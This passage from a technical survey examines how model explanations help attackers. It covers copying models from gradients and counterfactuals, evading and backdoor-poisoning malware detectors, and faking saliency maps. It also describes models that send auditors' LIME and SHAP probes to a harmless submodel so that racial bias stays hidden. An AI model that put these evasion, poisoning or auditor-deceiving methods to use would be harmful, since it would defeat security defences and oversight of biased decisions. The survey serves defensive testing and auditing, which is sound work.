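City-block distance is not, and its counterfactuals reveal less. The nearest one is now (2, 4), which shows that *b* has no more weight than *a*, but many lines would still fit. Like the two people who compared letters, the attacker needs a second boundary point, and asking about (5, 4) would only return (2, 4) again. Otto and colleagues show that *p* + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals are enough for a model with *p* features. The first shows the attacker which direction the counterfactuals move in, so the attacker can choose the other queries to return different points.

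The table shows how these counts change for a linear model with more features.

| Content of each reply | Replies needed, 2 features | Replies needed, 20 features | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 21 | All parameters |
| Score and gradient | 1 | 1 | All parameters |
| Score and gradient without signs | 2 | 2 | All parameters |
| Score and SHAP values | 2 | 2 | All parameters |
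| Decision and nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 | Boundary |
| Decision and nearest counterfactual, city-block distance | Up to 3 | Up to 21 | Boundary |

Some services return a "robust" counterfactual, which lies a safe margin beyond the boundary so that a small later change doesn't reverse the decision. Otto and colleagues find that the attacker then also needs the model's decision on each original input, which doubles the count under city-block distance. This is weak protection because a service that explains a decision normally states it too. Their result assumes that the attacker knows the size of the margin.

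Every count in the table depends on exact explanations. If the service rounded (2.2, 3.6) to whole numbers, the attacker would receive (2, 4), see a step of (−1, 0), and wrongly conclude that *b* has no influence. The proofs for counterfactuals also assume that features are continuous and that the explanation may change them freely, which excludes categories such as occupation and fixed facts such as age. In practice, services often use approximate search methods to find explanations, so an attacker has to collect more answers and fit a copy to them.

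### Gradients

The history of these attacks starts with Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. Their theoretical result concerns a neural network with one hidden layer of *h* units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each hidden unit switches on or off at a flat boundary. Between these boundaries the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. When an input crosses the boundary of unit *i*, the gradient jumps by $w_iA_i$, the weights of that unit, up to sign. The attacker picks a random line through the input space, finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. After finding *h* jumps, the attacker solves a set of linear equations to find the signs.

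With gradients, the number of queries grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of features *d*. With scores alone, it must grow at least in proportion to *d* × *h*, because each reply supplies less information. For example, a network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image) and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. A score supplies one number, while a score with its gradient supplies 785, so 100 replies with gradients could in principle supply enough numbers to determine every parameter. The proof requires exact gradients and linearly independent weight vectors $A_i$, and it does not cover deeper networks.

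For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained copies to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, copying a convolutional network to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 with predictions alone. For the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the attacker tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18. These experiments measured accuracy on the task, so they are better evidence about theft than about rehearsal.

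An attacker without suitable images can train a second network, a generator, to create them. Training the generator requires the target model's gradient, which an attacker without explanations must estimate from many predictions. MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues, gets the gradient from the explanation instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while the baseline without explanations needed 20 million. Even at one query per second, MEGEX would take 29 days, so it is less of a threat to an operator who limits queries per account than the attacks on simpler models are.

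Smoothing the gradients gives unreliable protection. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of an input to produce a cleaner saliency map. Milli and colleagues found that it helped the attacker practically as much as raw gradients did. The MEGEX attack worked with SmoothGrad on pictures of clothing and house numbers but less well on CIFAR-10. The effect evidently varies with the model and the attack, so an operator would have to measure it.

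### Counterfactuals

Aïvodji and colleagues copied a neural network without assuming exact geometry. They sent it a batch of inputs, collected the decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a new network on both. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, a widely used tool that doesn't guarantee finding the nearest one. On Adult, a set of US census records labelled by income, 1,000 queries gave about 93% fidelity when the attacker knew how often each value of each feature occurred but not how the features were related. An attacker who knew nothing about the data and picked inputs uniformly at random reached 84% to 86%. Knowing the original network's architecture made no significant difference.

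The same attacker without counterfactuals reached only 81% after 8,059 queries on realistic records. The gap probably overstates how much information the counterfactuals add. On the Florida records, the label-only copies reached 71% fidelity with one architecture and 85% when the attacker could choose among several, so much of the baseline's weakness came from how the experimenters trained it. Each counterfactual query also yields two labelled points, one from each class, so some of the benefit may come from having more data and balanced classes. Still, 250 counterfactual queries produced about 90% fidelity, higher than even the stronger baseline.

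An attacker could send all these queries in one batch, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary use, and can spread them over several accounts. The copy matches the original model even more closely when the service returns several different counterfactuals per request to give people a choice of what to change. Oksuz and colleagues report that Kuppa and Le-Khac obtained a similar advantage on cybersecurity data, copying both neural networks and gradient-boosted trees.

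Training on one-sided counterfactuals tends to put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. On the small model, the attacker has a flagged point at (3, 4) and a passing point at about (2.2, 3.6), right beside the true boundary. A training method that draws the boundary midway between them would put it near (2.6, 3.8), where the real score is still 1, so the copy would pass inputs that the real model flags. *DualCF* (2022) corrects this shift by also requesting a counterfactual of the counterfactual. This second counterfactual is just on the flagged side, so the attacker knows the true boundary lies between two points that are close together. *DualCF* reports high-fidelity copies from far fewer queries than one-sided attacks needed.

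*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows that an attacker can recover a decision tree exactly. Each split in a tree tests a single feature, so the tree divides the input space into boxes. The attacker asks about the centre of the space, say (0.5, 0.5), and receives the nearest counterfactual, (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature changed, so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 for that feature. The attacker cuts the space there and repeats the question inside each piece. A piece that contains no counterfactual needs no more cuts, because every input in it gets the same decision. Once no piece needs cutting, the attacker has a copy that provably agrees with the original everywhere. The method also works on random forests, which combine many trees, because their regions are boxes too.

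In the worst case, the attack needs many queries. The paper's bound is about 2.1 million for a tree with 30 thresholds spread evenly over ten features. The trees in the experiments were much easier to copy. The attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older exact method, and for random forests the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest. But PathFinding uses a different kind of reply, an identifier for the branch an input reaches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of counterfactuals.

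The guarantee assumes an idealised service that always finds the true nearest counterfactual and lets the caller restrict the search to any chosen box. A letter explaining a decision to a loan applicant does neither. But approximate counterfactuals can also help an attacker. When Khouna and colleagues reran the attacks that train a copy, approximate counterfactuals from DiCE produced better copies than optimal ones did. The researchers suggest this happened because the approximate counterfactuals were more varied and did not all lie next to the model's decision boundary.

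### LIME and SHAP

An attacker can also use LIME and SHAP explanations to choose the next queries. In *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), the attacker starts with one or more sample inputs per class and requests an explanation for each. A LIME explanation lists the most important features and the range of values in which each one supported the decision. The attacker creates new inputs by setting those features to values near the ends of the ranges, where the decision is likely to change, and trains a copy of the model on the outputs. With SHAP, the attacker learns which features to change but not by how much.

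The attack worked on decision trees, logistic regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models. It took 100 queries to closely copy a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data, while complex trees required more queries and more varied starting samples. The attacker had to know the type of model, the class names and the permitted range of each feature, which is realistic for many medical and financial services. Oksuz and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that nobody can calculate how many queries the attack saved on the breast cancer model, because no query count has been published for the older equation-solving attack on that model.

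*AUTOLYCUS* treats SHAP values as too uninformative to reveal a model's decision boundary. That is reasonable for the trees it attacked, but two exact SHAP explanations are enough to recover every weight of a linear model with independent features, as the small model showed. A hospital that releases SHAP values for a logistic regression could therefore make the model easier to copy than the *AUTOLYCUS* results suggest.

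The *AUTOLYCUS* attack failed on images because pixel-by-pixel explanations gave too little guidance on what to change. Other attacks can still use LIME to copy image models. Yan and colleagues had no real images, but they trained copies to reproduce the original model's explanations as well as its predictions. With LIME or Grad-CAM (a kind of saliency map), their method beat two attacks that used predictions alone. An operator's test should therefore include other ways of using explanations besides the one in *AUTOLYCUS*.

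### Running the test on a deployed model

An operator can measure the risk by attacking a private instance of the system, once with explanations and once without:

1. Fix the attacker. Write down what data the attacker has, what they know about the model, and whether the service returns decisions, probabilities or scores, and to how many decimal places.
2. Build the strongest attack that uses no explanations. Try several architectures for the copy, balance the classes, and let the attacker estimate gradients from scores if the service returns them. A careless baseline makes any explanation look dangerous.
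3. Add the explanation and change nothing else. The inputs, the copy's architecture and the training effort should stay the same. Then run a second pair of attacks in which each attacker may choose queries adaptively, since much of the value of LIME or a counterfactual lies in guiding the next question.
4. Plot fidelity against the number of queries for both attackers, averaged over repeated runs. At any budget the vertical gap between the curves is the marginal leakage, and the horizontal gap is the number of queries saved.
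5. Count the model evaluations inside each explanation as well as the requests. A hundred typical LIME explanations use half a million.

Measuring fidelity at several query counts is more informative than measuring it only at the highest. On the census data, the copy made by Aïvodji and colleagues' attacker with partial knowledge had 86% fidelity after 100 queries, 90% after 250 and 93% after 1,000. Reducing the query limit from 1,000 to 100 would therefore have lowered the copy's fidelity by only seven percentage points.

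Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. It can be high on ordinary records even if the copy has missed whole branches of a tree that those records seldom reach, and an attacker may look for those branches. Khouna and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity on 3,000 points spread uniformly over the input space. An operator would want both figures and, if evasion is a concern, a third for inputs close to the decision boundary.

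Counting evaluations misses most of the gain from gradients, which take little compute. An attacker would need 785 queries to estimate one gradient from scores for a 784-pixel image, or 7,850 for the ten gradients in Milli and colleagues' digit experiment. That is more than the 1,000 predictions that achieved the same accuracy without gradients. The attacker in that experiment gained because each reply contained so much information, and a limit on requests would not have detected this.

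## Cybersecurity: testing whether explanations help attackers escape detection

Explanations can also help attackers evade a detector without copying it first. Vendors still show customers the reasons for alerts because security teams receive more alerts than they can check. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per team, of which analysts ignore 62%.

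### What defenders gain from explanations

Some explanations are meant to help analysts sort alerts. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) describes a neural network that separates important alerts from irrelevant ones. Explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP ranked the features behind the important alerts, and the top-ranked features closely matched those that an analyst at TalTech, an Estonian university, had identified. The comparison involved only one analyst and doesn't show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

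Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured how accurately twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each participant judged 16 alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a hybrid, a confidence display that opened to show a rationale. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals took the longest, at 21.2 seconds per alert against 16.7 for written rationales. Because every alert came with some kind of explanation, the experiment cannot show whether explaining helps at all. It was also small, and the gap between the best and worst styles amounts to about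 16 judgements out of 96 for each style.

Analysts may also trust explained alerts too much. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept a model's output even when it was less accurate, if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom worried that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive.

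Ten of those 18 practitioners would use explanations to check whether the model was working correctly. A detector can do well in tests by relying on an accident of the data, such as the address of the laboratory machine that launched the attacks, and a ranking of features can expose this. In *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues show engineers how to find and remove such features from a network detector, and also how explanations can mislead them. Of the 75 studies they classified, 58% aimed to help the people who use detectors, but they found user studies in only 14% of cases.

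Explanation methods can also rank features wrongly. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal and colleagues (2023) found that these methods disagreed widely about which features mattered in security data. Part of the problem is that LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of an input, some of which describe impossible traffic, such as a non-TCP connection carrying TCP flags. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) changed how LIME made its altered copies and repaired those that broke the rules of network traffic. They then measured the correlation between LIME's ranking and the effect of replacing the top features. It changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons. A faulty ranking could lead an engineer to remove the wrong feature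 or an attacker to waste effort disguising it.

### How a ranking guides evasion

Suppose the small model from earlier, 2*a* + *b* − 8, is a malware detector, and an attacker's file at (3, 4) scores 2. If the attacker can lower only one feature by one unit, lowering *a* removes the flag and lowering *b* does not. The gradient, (2, 1), shows that *a* affects the score more. Without it, an attacker choosing at random would be right half the time, and with thousands of features would rarely pick one that matters.

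The SHAP values, (2, 2), don't show this difference, but they do show that returning either feature to its average would lower the score by 2, which is enough.

Attackers can automate the use of gradients with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by a small amount in the direction that raises the model's error. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on neural-network intrusion detectors, with steps of a tenth of each feature's range, and it succeeded 63.7% of the time. Many of the altered inputs broke the rules of network traffic, and after the researchers corrected them, the success rate fell to 51.5%. For a stronger version that takes repeated steps, the rate fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. Neither attack accounted for these corrections, so an attacker who searched only among valid inputs might do better.

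An attack that obeys such rules may still not work. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that most features in Android malware detection record whether an app contains a particular permission or piece of code. Adding a feature means inserting the corresponding code, and removing one may stop the malware from doing what it was written to do. For example, if an explanation shows that a detector reacts mainly to the code that steals passwords, an attacker who needs that code can do little with the information.

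### Guided and unguided changes compared

*When Explanations Help Attackers*, a 2026 paper by Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison. Their detector was a neural network that read six numbers from each of the first ten packets in a connection. The researchers computed SHAP values for 100 malicious connections and found that the most influential feature was time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. For each connection, they then tried changing the three most influential features, one at a time, in whole-number steps until the detector's output flipped. Changing a single feature got 94% of connections past the detector. When they picked up to three features at random instead, 54% got past.

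The marginal leakage is 40 percentage points when measured against choosing features at random, but that is a weak baseline. Both attackers in the experiment could query the detector repeatedly, so an attacker without an explanation could have tried every feature in turn. This search would succeed wherever the guided attack did, because the guided attack also changed only one feature at a time. SHAP therefore reduced the number of queries needed but did not make new evasions possible. The reduction matters if the detector's owner logs or limits queries, and much less if the attacker has a copy of the detector.

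The researchers computed the SHAP values from the target itself, using a variant of the method that relies on a neural network's internal workings. They altered the model's input features, keeping to values that network protocols allow, but did not replay live attacks to check that the traffic still worked. A sender can set a packet's time-to-live, but packet direction, another influential feature, depends on which machine sends the packet. A defender could also use the ranking to ask why time-to-live mattered so much. The data came from a virtual test network, and the detector may have partly learned how that network was built.

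ANR GRIFIN's *Article published in the International Journal of Information Security* (2025) announces an explanation-driven attack on several network detectors, which it treats as black boxes. Mangiacapre and colleagues attribute this line of work to Okada and colleagues, and say it makes realistic changes to actual traffic while keeping the attack malicious. Vendors could not stop such an attack by switching off their own explanations.

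Attackers can also get guidance without explanations. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) trained a generator on 3,799 Windows programs to choose which system functions a malicious file should appear to use. Adding 20 of the chosen functions cut the share of malware that the detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. The generator beat random additions and a method based on how often functions occur, at every number of additions tested from 5 to 50. The generator only adds functions, which should leave the malware working, but the experiments used lists of features and did not run modified files.

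*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes another attack, MAB-Malware, which modifies a malware file until it evades detection and then removes the unnecessary modifications. The remaining changes amount to an explanation that the attacker obtained by trial and error. MAB-Malware's developers report evasion rates of 74% to 97% against open-source detectors and 32% to 48% against commercial antivirus products. Results like these are a fairer baseline than random changes for judging how much a vendor's explanation helps an attacker.

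Whether a surrogate can replace the target's explanation seems to depend on the task. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) reports that earlier black-box attacks on network detectors had low success rates because changes that fooled a neural network often failed against a tree-based model, and vice versa. A vendor's real explanations would be most useful to an attacker when attacks transfer this poorly between models.

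### Poisoning a detector through shared threat feeds

Evasion changes a file after the detector has been trained, but Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, used explanations to tamper with the training itself. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so many rely on threat feeds to which anyone can submit samples. A set of antivirus engines labels each file. The attacker can't control these labels, but can plant a pattern in harmless files and submit them, and the engines correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on the feed learns to associate the pattern with harmless files. The attacker then adds the same pattern to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

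The pattern, or backdoor, consists of a few features set to particular values, and SHAP helps the attacker choose both the features and the values. A positive SHAP value means that a feature pushes a file's classification towards "malware", and a negative one means that it pushes it towards "harmless". Suppose an attacker has SHAP values for three features on two files. The first feature has +3 and −3, the second +0.1 and −0.1, and the third −2 and −2. The plain sums are 0, 0 and −4, so the third feature points consistently to harmless files. If the attacker ignores the signs, the sums are 6, 0.2 and 4, and the first feature is the most influential.

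Severi and colleagues built two main kinds of backdoor from these sums. The independent strategy takes the most influential features and gives each one a value that the model doesn't strongly associate with either harmless or malicious files, either because the value is rare or because its SHAP values, ignoring signs, add up to almost zero. A fairly small number of poisoned files can then determine how the model treats those values. The combined strategy aims to make the backdoor resemble harmless files. It picks the feature that points most strongly to harmless files and a value for it that is common in them, discards every file without that value, and repeats the process on the rest. The final combination therefore already occurs in real, harmless software.

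The researchers tested the backdoors on three datasets. EMBER describes 1.1 million Windows files by 2,351 features each, and its training set has 600,000 labelled files. Contagio contains 10,000 PDFs, and Drebin contains about 129,000 Android apps. The table shows what share of the malware the poisoned detectors still caught after the researchers added the backdoor to it. For the Windows models, they counted only malware that a clean detector had recognised, so the detection rate started at 100%.

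| Detector | Source of the SHAP values | Features in the backdoor | Training data poisoned | Backdoored malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, boosted trees | Target | 8, freely chosen | 0.25% | 30.9% |
| Windows, boosted trees | Target | 8, freely chosen | 1% | 2.8% |
| Windows, neural network | Target | 32, freely chosen | 1% | 5.1% |
| Windows, boosted trees | Target, using queries only | 17 that an attacker can edit | 1% | 44.6% |
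| PDF, random forest | Target | 30 that an attacker can edit | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Android, linear model | Surrogate | 30 that an attacker can edit | 2% | 42.9% |

Ordinary tests would hardly have revealed the problem. Accuracy of the boosted trees on clean Windows files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

The attack also worked without access to the target model. A backdoor designed on a neural network and planted in the boosted trees' training data cut detection by about 82% when the attacker could choose features freely. When the attacker could use only the 17 editable features, backdoors designed on a surrogate model left detection at 54.5% for the trees and 56.8% for the neural network. The attacker still had to know which features the detector used.

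Severi and colleagues checked more thoroughly than most whether the altered files worked. They wrote a tool to add the backdoor pattern to real Windows programs, tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files for each model, and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The tool could not add the pattern to about a quarter to a third of the harmless files, mostly because they were already too large. The rest were still judged harmless. Of the 100 malicious files, 47 still behaved maliciously after the tool added the pattern for the boosted-tree model. That rate would be enough for an attacker, who needs only enough working files for a campaign, but it is far below what the feature-level results suggest. For PDFs and Android apps, the researchers relied on edits meant to preserve behaviour, such as adding permissions to an app without removing any.

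They also tried three defences that looked for suspicious files using only the 32 most important features. The most effective was an isolation forest, which looks for rare and unusual records. Against the independent strategies, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and restored detection to above 99%, but it also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 harmless files. When it used all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files, so knowing which features matter helped the defender as well as the attacker.

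The isolation forest caught only about 200 of the 6,000 files poisoned with the combined strategy. Another defence, which discards the 15% of harmless files with the most suspicious statistics, caught 904 in the neural network's data and raised detection from 85% to 97%, but caught few in the trees' data. However, making the poisoned files harder to find also made the backdoor weaker. When the combined backdoor was limited to the 17 editable features, the Windows detectors still caught 83% to 85% of the malware carrying it, even with no defence in place.

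Every backdoor in the study used SHAP in some form, so the results do not show how much SHAP added over other ways of choosing features. An attacker who knew the training data could have used simpler statistics, and tree-based models produce their own importance rankings.

Later research points to another way of poisoning a threat feed. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), three generators altered harmless files so that a detector classified them as malware, with success rates between 84% and 97%. If the engines that label a threat feed also misclassified these files, the files would enter the training data labelled as malware, and a detector trained on them could block legitimate software. The generators attacked the detectors they were built for, so a feed that combines several engines might be harder to poison.

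### What vendors can safely show customers

Attackers can also read the explanations a vendor provides for defenders. A criminal can buy the product, scan their own malware and read the reasons for each alert, and an intruder who takes over an analyst's account can read the same explanations as the analyst. Nadeem and colleagues point out that users and attackers use explanations in similar ways but with opposite aims, so limiting attackers' access takes special measures.

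The details most useful for evasion are often not the ones analysts want first. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees wanted a short summary, concrete signs such as a known malicious domain, and advice on what to do next. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores while handling an alert in real time. A vendor could therefore leave exact SHAP values out of the standard alert with little loss to analysts, and keep them for senior staff who investigate incidents or refine the detector. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees similarly wanted the vendor to redact explanations according to how much it trusted the customer. Naming a malicious domain also helps the attacker, who can register another, but it reveals little about how the model weighs everything else.

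Counterfactuals are a harder case because Rajhans's version let analysts move sliders and watch the decision change, which would be very useful to an attacker planning an evasion. But the hybrid of confidence and rationale scored at least as well without a counterfactual. A vendor who chose the hybrid would be wise to round the confidence score, since precise scores let an attacker estimate the model's gradient. The rounding should be no coarser than necessary, because Rajhans deliberately used continuous scales to keep analysts from fixing on a "high" or "low" label.

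A vendor can test how much its explanations help attackers by giving four attackers the same malware and the same number of queries. The first makes random changes, the second searches by trial and error, the third uses explanations of a surrogate model that imitates the detector, and the fourth receives the product's real explanations. The vendor should count a success only if the altered file evades the detector and still causes harm when run in a sandbox. It should then compare the fourth attacker's success rate with the better of the second and third. If the difference is small, hiding the explanations would mostly inconvenience customers.

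A vendor that finds a large gap can release less detail or add randomness to its explanations, but the second and third attackers would still be a threat. To counter them, it has to strengthen the detector. *REPLICANT* describes adversarial training as one of the few defences with a consistent record against evasion. The vendor searches for the alterations of each training file that fool the model most, then trains the model to classify the altered files correctly. To guard against poisoning, the vendor can screen threat-feed files before training and compare the new detector's verdicts with those of a detector trained only on files the company has vetted itself.

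## Testing whether an explanation can be falsified

The attackers described so far gained from accurate explanations. An analyst, patient or regulator may instead worry that the explanation they receive is false. Someone can falsify it through the input, the model, or the wider system that computes and delivers it. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) classifies attacks by these three points, which is useful because different people have access to each.

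Anyone who supplies or handles an input, from a loan applicant to an intruder on a hospital network, can alter it. Fewer people can change the model: its supplier, a cloud platform that trains it for a customer, or an intruder who replaces the file. Contributors of training data can influence it indirectly. The operator normally controls everything else, including the explanation tool, its settings and the records an auditor sees. An operator under audit can usually alter the input, the model and the explanation tool, and may have the most to lose from a true explanation.

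Such an operator might want to hide that a model relies on race. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that a user might want the opposite. The user could alter an input so that a decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature, and then contest the decision.

### Altering the input

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a picture of a dog until its saliency map looked like the map for a picture of a cat. The alteration was hardly visible and the classifier's output barely moved. Their method starts from the original image *x* and adjusts the pixels in small steps to minimise

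$$\|h(x') - h^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

*x′* is the altered image, *h* the saliency map, $h^t$ the map the attacker wants, and *g* the model's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second penalises any change in the output, and γ sets the balance between them. The researchers tested the attack on 100 random images for each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Each of the attack's few thousand steps uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the model itself or perhaps a good copy.

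The paper blames curvature. On the small model from earlier, inputs with equal scores lie on straight lines, so the gradient is the same everywhere and no change to an input can alter it. Now take a model with a kink:

$$f(a,b) = a + 2b + \max(a-b,\,0) - 8$$

The inputs (3.01, 2.99) and (2.99, 3.01) both score 1.01. But the gradient is (2, 1) at the first and (1, 2) at the second, so a change of 0.02 in each feature reverses which one looks more important. Many neural networks contain large numbers of such kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, in networks with rounded kinks, the direction of the gradient can turn by at most the largest curvature of the surface of equal output multiplied by the distance travelled along that surface.

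This suggests a defence, which is to round the kinks off. The paper replaces max(*z*, 0) with the function

$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

which bends more gently as β gets smaller. With β = 1, the two gradients in the example become roughly (1.505, 1.495) and (1.495, 1.505), and the reversal almost disappears. On manipulated images, lowering β brought back the original saliency map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found such maps substantially harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad, the averaging method mentioned earlier, gave comparable protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

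The smoothed explanation describes a slightly different model from the one that made the decision. In the example, it gives *a* and *b* almost equal importance, which is a fair description of the neighbourhood but wrong at either point. A company that has to explain the procedure "actually applied" might find this hard to defend. Training the model to be smoother avoids the mismatch, because the decision and the explanation then come from the same network. In a 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues did this in three ways: rounding the kinks, penalising large weights and penalising curvature directly. Using all three produced the most stable maps. They tested stability by adding random noise to small colour photographs, which is a milder challenge than an attack designed to produce a particular map.

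*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, develops another defence, which attacks the explanations during training so that the model learns to resist. The dissertation also shows that different kinds of robustness can conflict when attackers have different aims. One attacker wants to change the explanation while keeping the decision the same. Another wants to change the decision while keeping the old explanation, and a model whose explanations rarely change might help that attacker. An auditor therefore can't assume that a stable explanation is true.

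### Building a model that recognises the auditor's questions

LIME and the general version of SHAP do not use gradients, but many of the altered copies of records they submit to a model describe people who could not exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that detect such copies. Each contains a biased model, a harmless model and a detector, which sends realistic records to the biased model and artificial-looking ones to the harmless model. The owner builds the detector by making altered copies of their own data, as LIME or SHAP would, and training an ordinary classifier to tell them from the originals.

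Suppose the biased model flags everyone in one racial group and nobody else, while the harmless model flags people according to an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, *z*. An auditor runs LIME with 1,000 altered copies, or probes, and the detector recognises 950 of them. Assume that race and *z* are each "yes" in half of the probes, independently of one another and of whether the detector recognises the probe. This example ignores the extra weight LIME gives to nearby probes.

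- Among probes from the targeted group, the 5% that reach the biased model all get flagged, as do half of the other 95%. The total is 52.5%.
- Among the remaining probes, the biased model flags nobody and the harmless model again flags half, for a total of 47.5%.
- Among probes where *z* is "yes", the harmless model flags all of its 95% and the biased model flags half of its 5%, which makes 97.5%. Where *z* is "no", the figure is 2.5%.

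LIME's weights are the differences, 0.05 for race and 0.95 for *z*. For real applicants, the true weights are 1 for race and 0 for *z*. More generally, if the detector recognises a share *q* of the probes, race gets a weight of 1 − *q* and *z* gets *q*. In this simplified case, *z* therefore outranks race once the detector recognises more than half of the probes. In practice, LIME's distance weighting could help the auditor, because it gives the most weight to the probes closest to the real record, which are probably the ones the detector is most likely to miss.

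Slack and colleagues tested the method with biased models that used only race or gender. The table gives the results for versions with one irrelevant feature.

| Data | Sensitive feature | Records where LIME no longer ranked it first | Records where SHAP no longer ranked it first | Real records on which the SHAP-fooling model still matched the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-offending) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
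| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models that fooled LIME made the same decisions as the biased model on every real record. Those that fooled SHAP sometimes applied the harmless model to real people, because the detector mistook their records for probes. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless model used two irrelevant features, because its contributions must add up to the output, which spreads the credit over several features. In that case, the attack displaced race in only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of Communities and Crime records.

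Changing the settings of the explanation tool gave no protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the researchers changed how quickly the weight of a copy falls with distance, and the attack on SHAP still worked when they changed the comparison data. Using both tools is more promising, because models built to fool LIME failed against SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) tested combinations of the two and found some that detected bias substantially better. But an owner who expects both tools could train the detector on both kinds of probe.

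The more direct defence is to test the model with realistic data. If the auditor in the example submitted 1,000 real records, the detector would send them to the biased model, and the difference between the racial groups would be plain without any explanation. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a method that automates part of this check by looking for answers that are abnormal for the inputs that produced them. The method detected models with concealed behaviour and reduced the effect of the attack on both LIME and SHAP.

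### Where realistic data cannot settle the matter

Suppose that *a* and *b* are always equal in real records. The owner of the small model can then replace 2*a* + *b* − 8 with 3*b* − 8. Every real person gets the same score as before, but the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (0, 3), so *a* no longer appears in the explanation. This helps an owner who doesn't want to disclose *a*. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this result. Real data usually fill only a thin slice of the input space, and an owner can keep a model's output fixed on that slice while freely choosing how the output changes in directions that leave the slice.

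The gradient (0, 3) is a correct description of the new model, so checking the arithmetic finds no error. Dombrowski and colleagues mention a defence that keeps only the part of an explanation that lies along the real data. In the example, both gradients then become (1.5, 1.5), so the owner gains nothing from the switch. But the auditor can't tell from the projected explanation which of the two features the model uses. The method also requires a good estimate of where the real data lie, which is harder to get for images than for two columns that always match.

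### Backdoors that trigger a false explanation

A manipulated model can also behave honestly until a particular pattern appears. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, start with a well-trained image classifier and train it further on a mixture of clean images and images carrying a trigger. The training rewards correct labels and, at the same time, penalises any difference between the model's explanation and the one the attacker has chosen:

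$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error} + \lambda\times\text{distance from the chosen explanation}$$

For clean images, the attacker keeps the original model's explanation, so nothing looks unusual. For images with the trigger, the attacker can change only the explanation, or change both the decision and the explanation so that the explanation draws the analyst's attention away from the trigger. The attacker can also change the decision but keep the original explanation, which hides that anything has happened.

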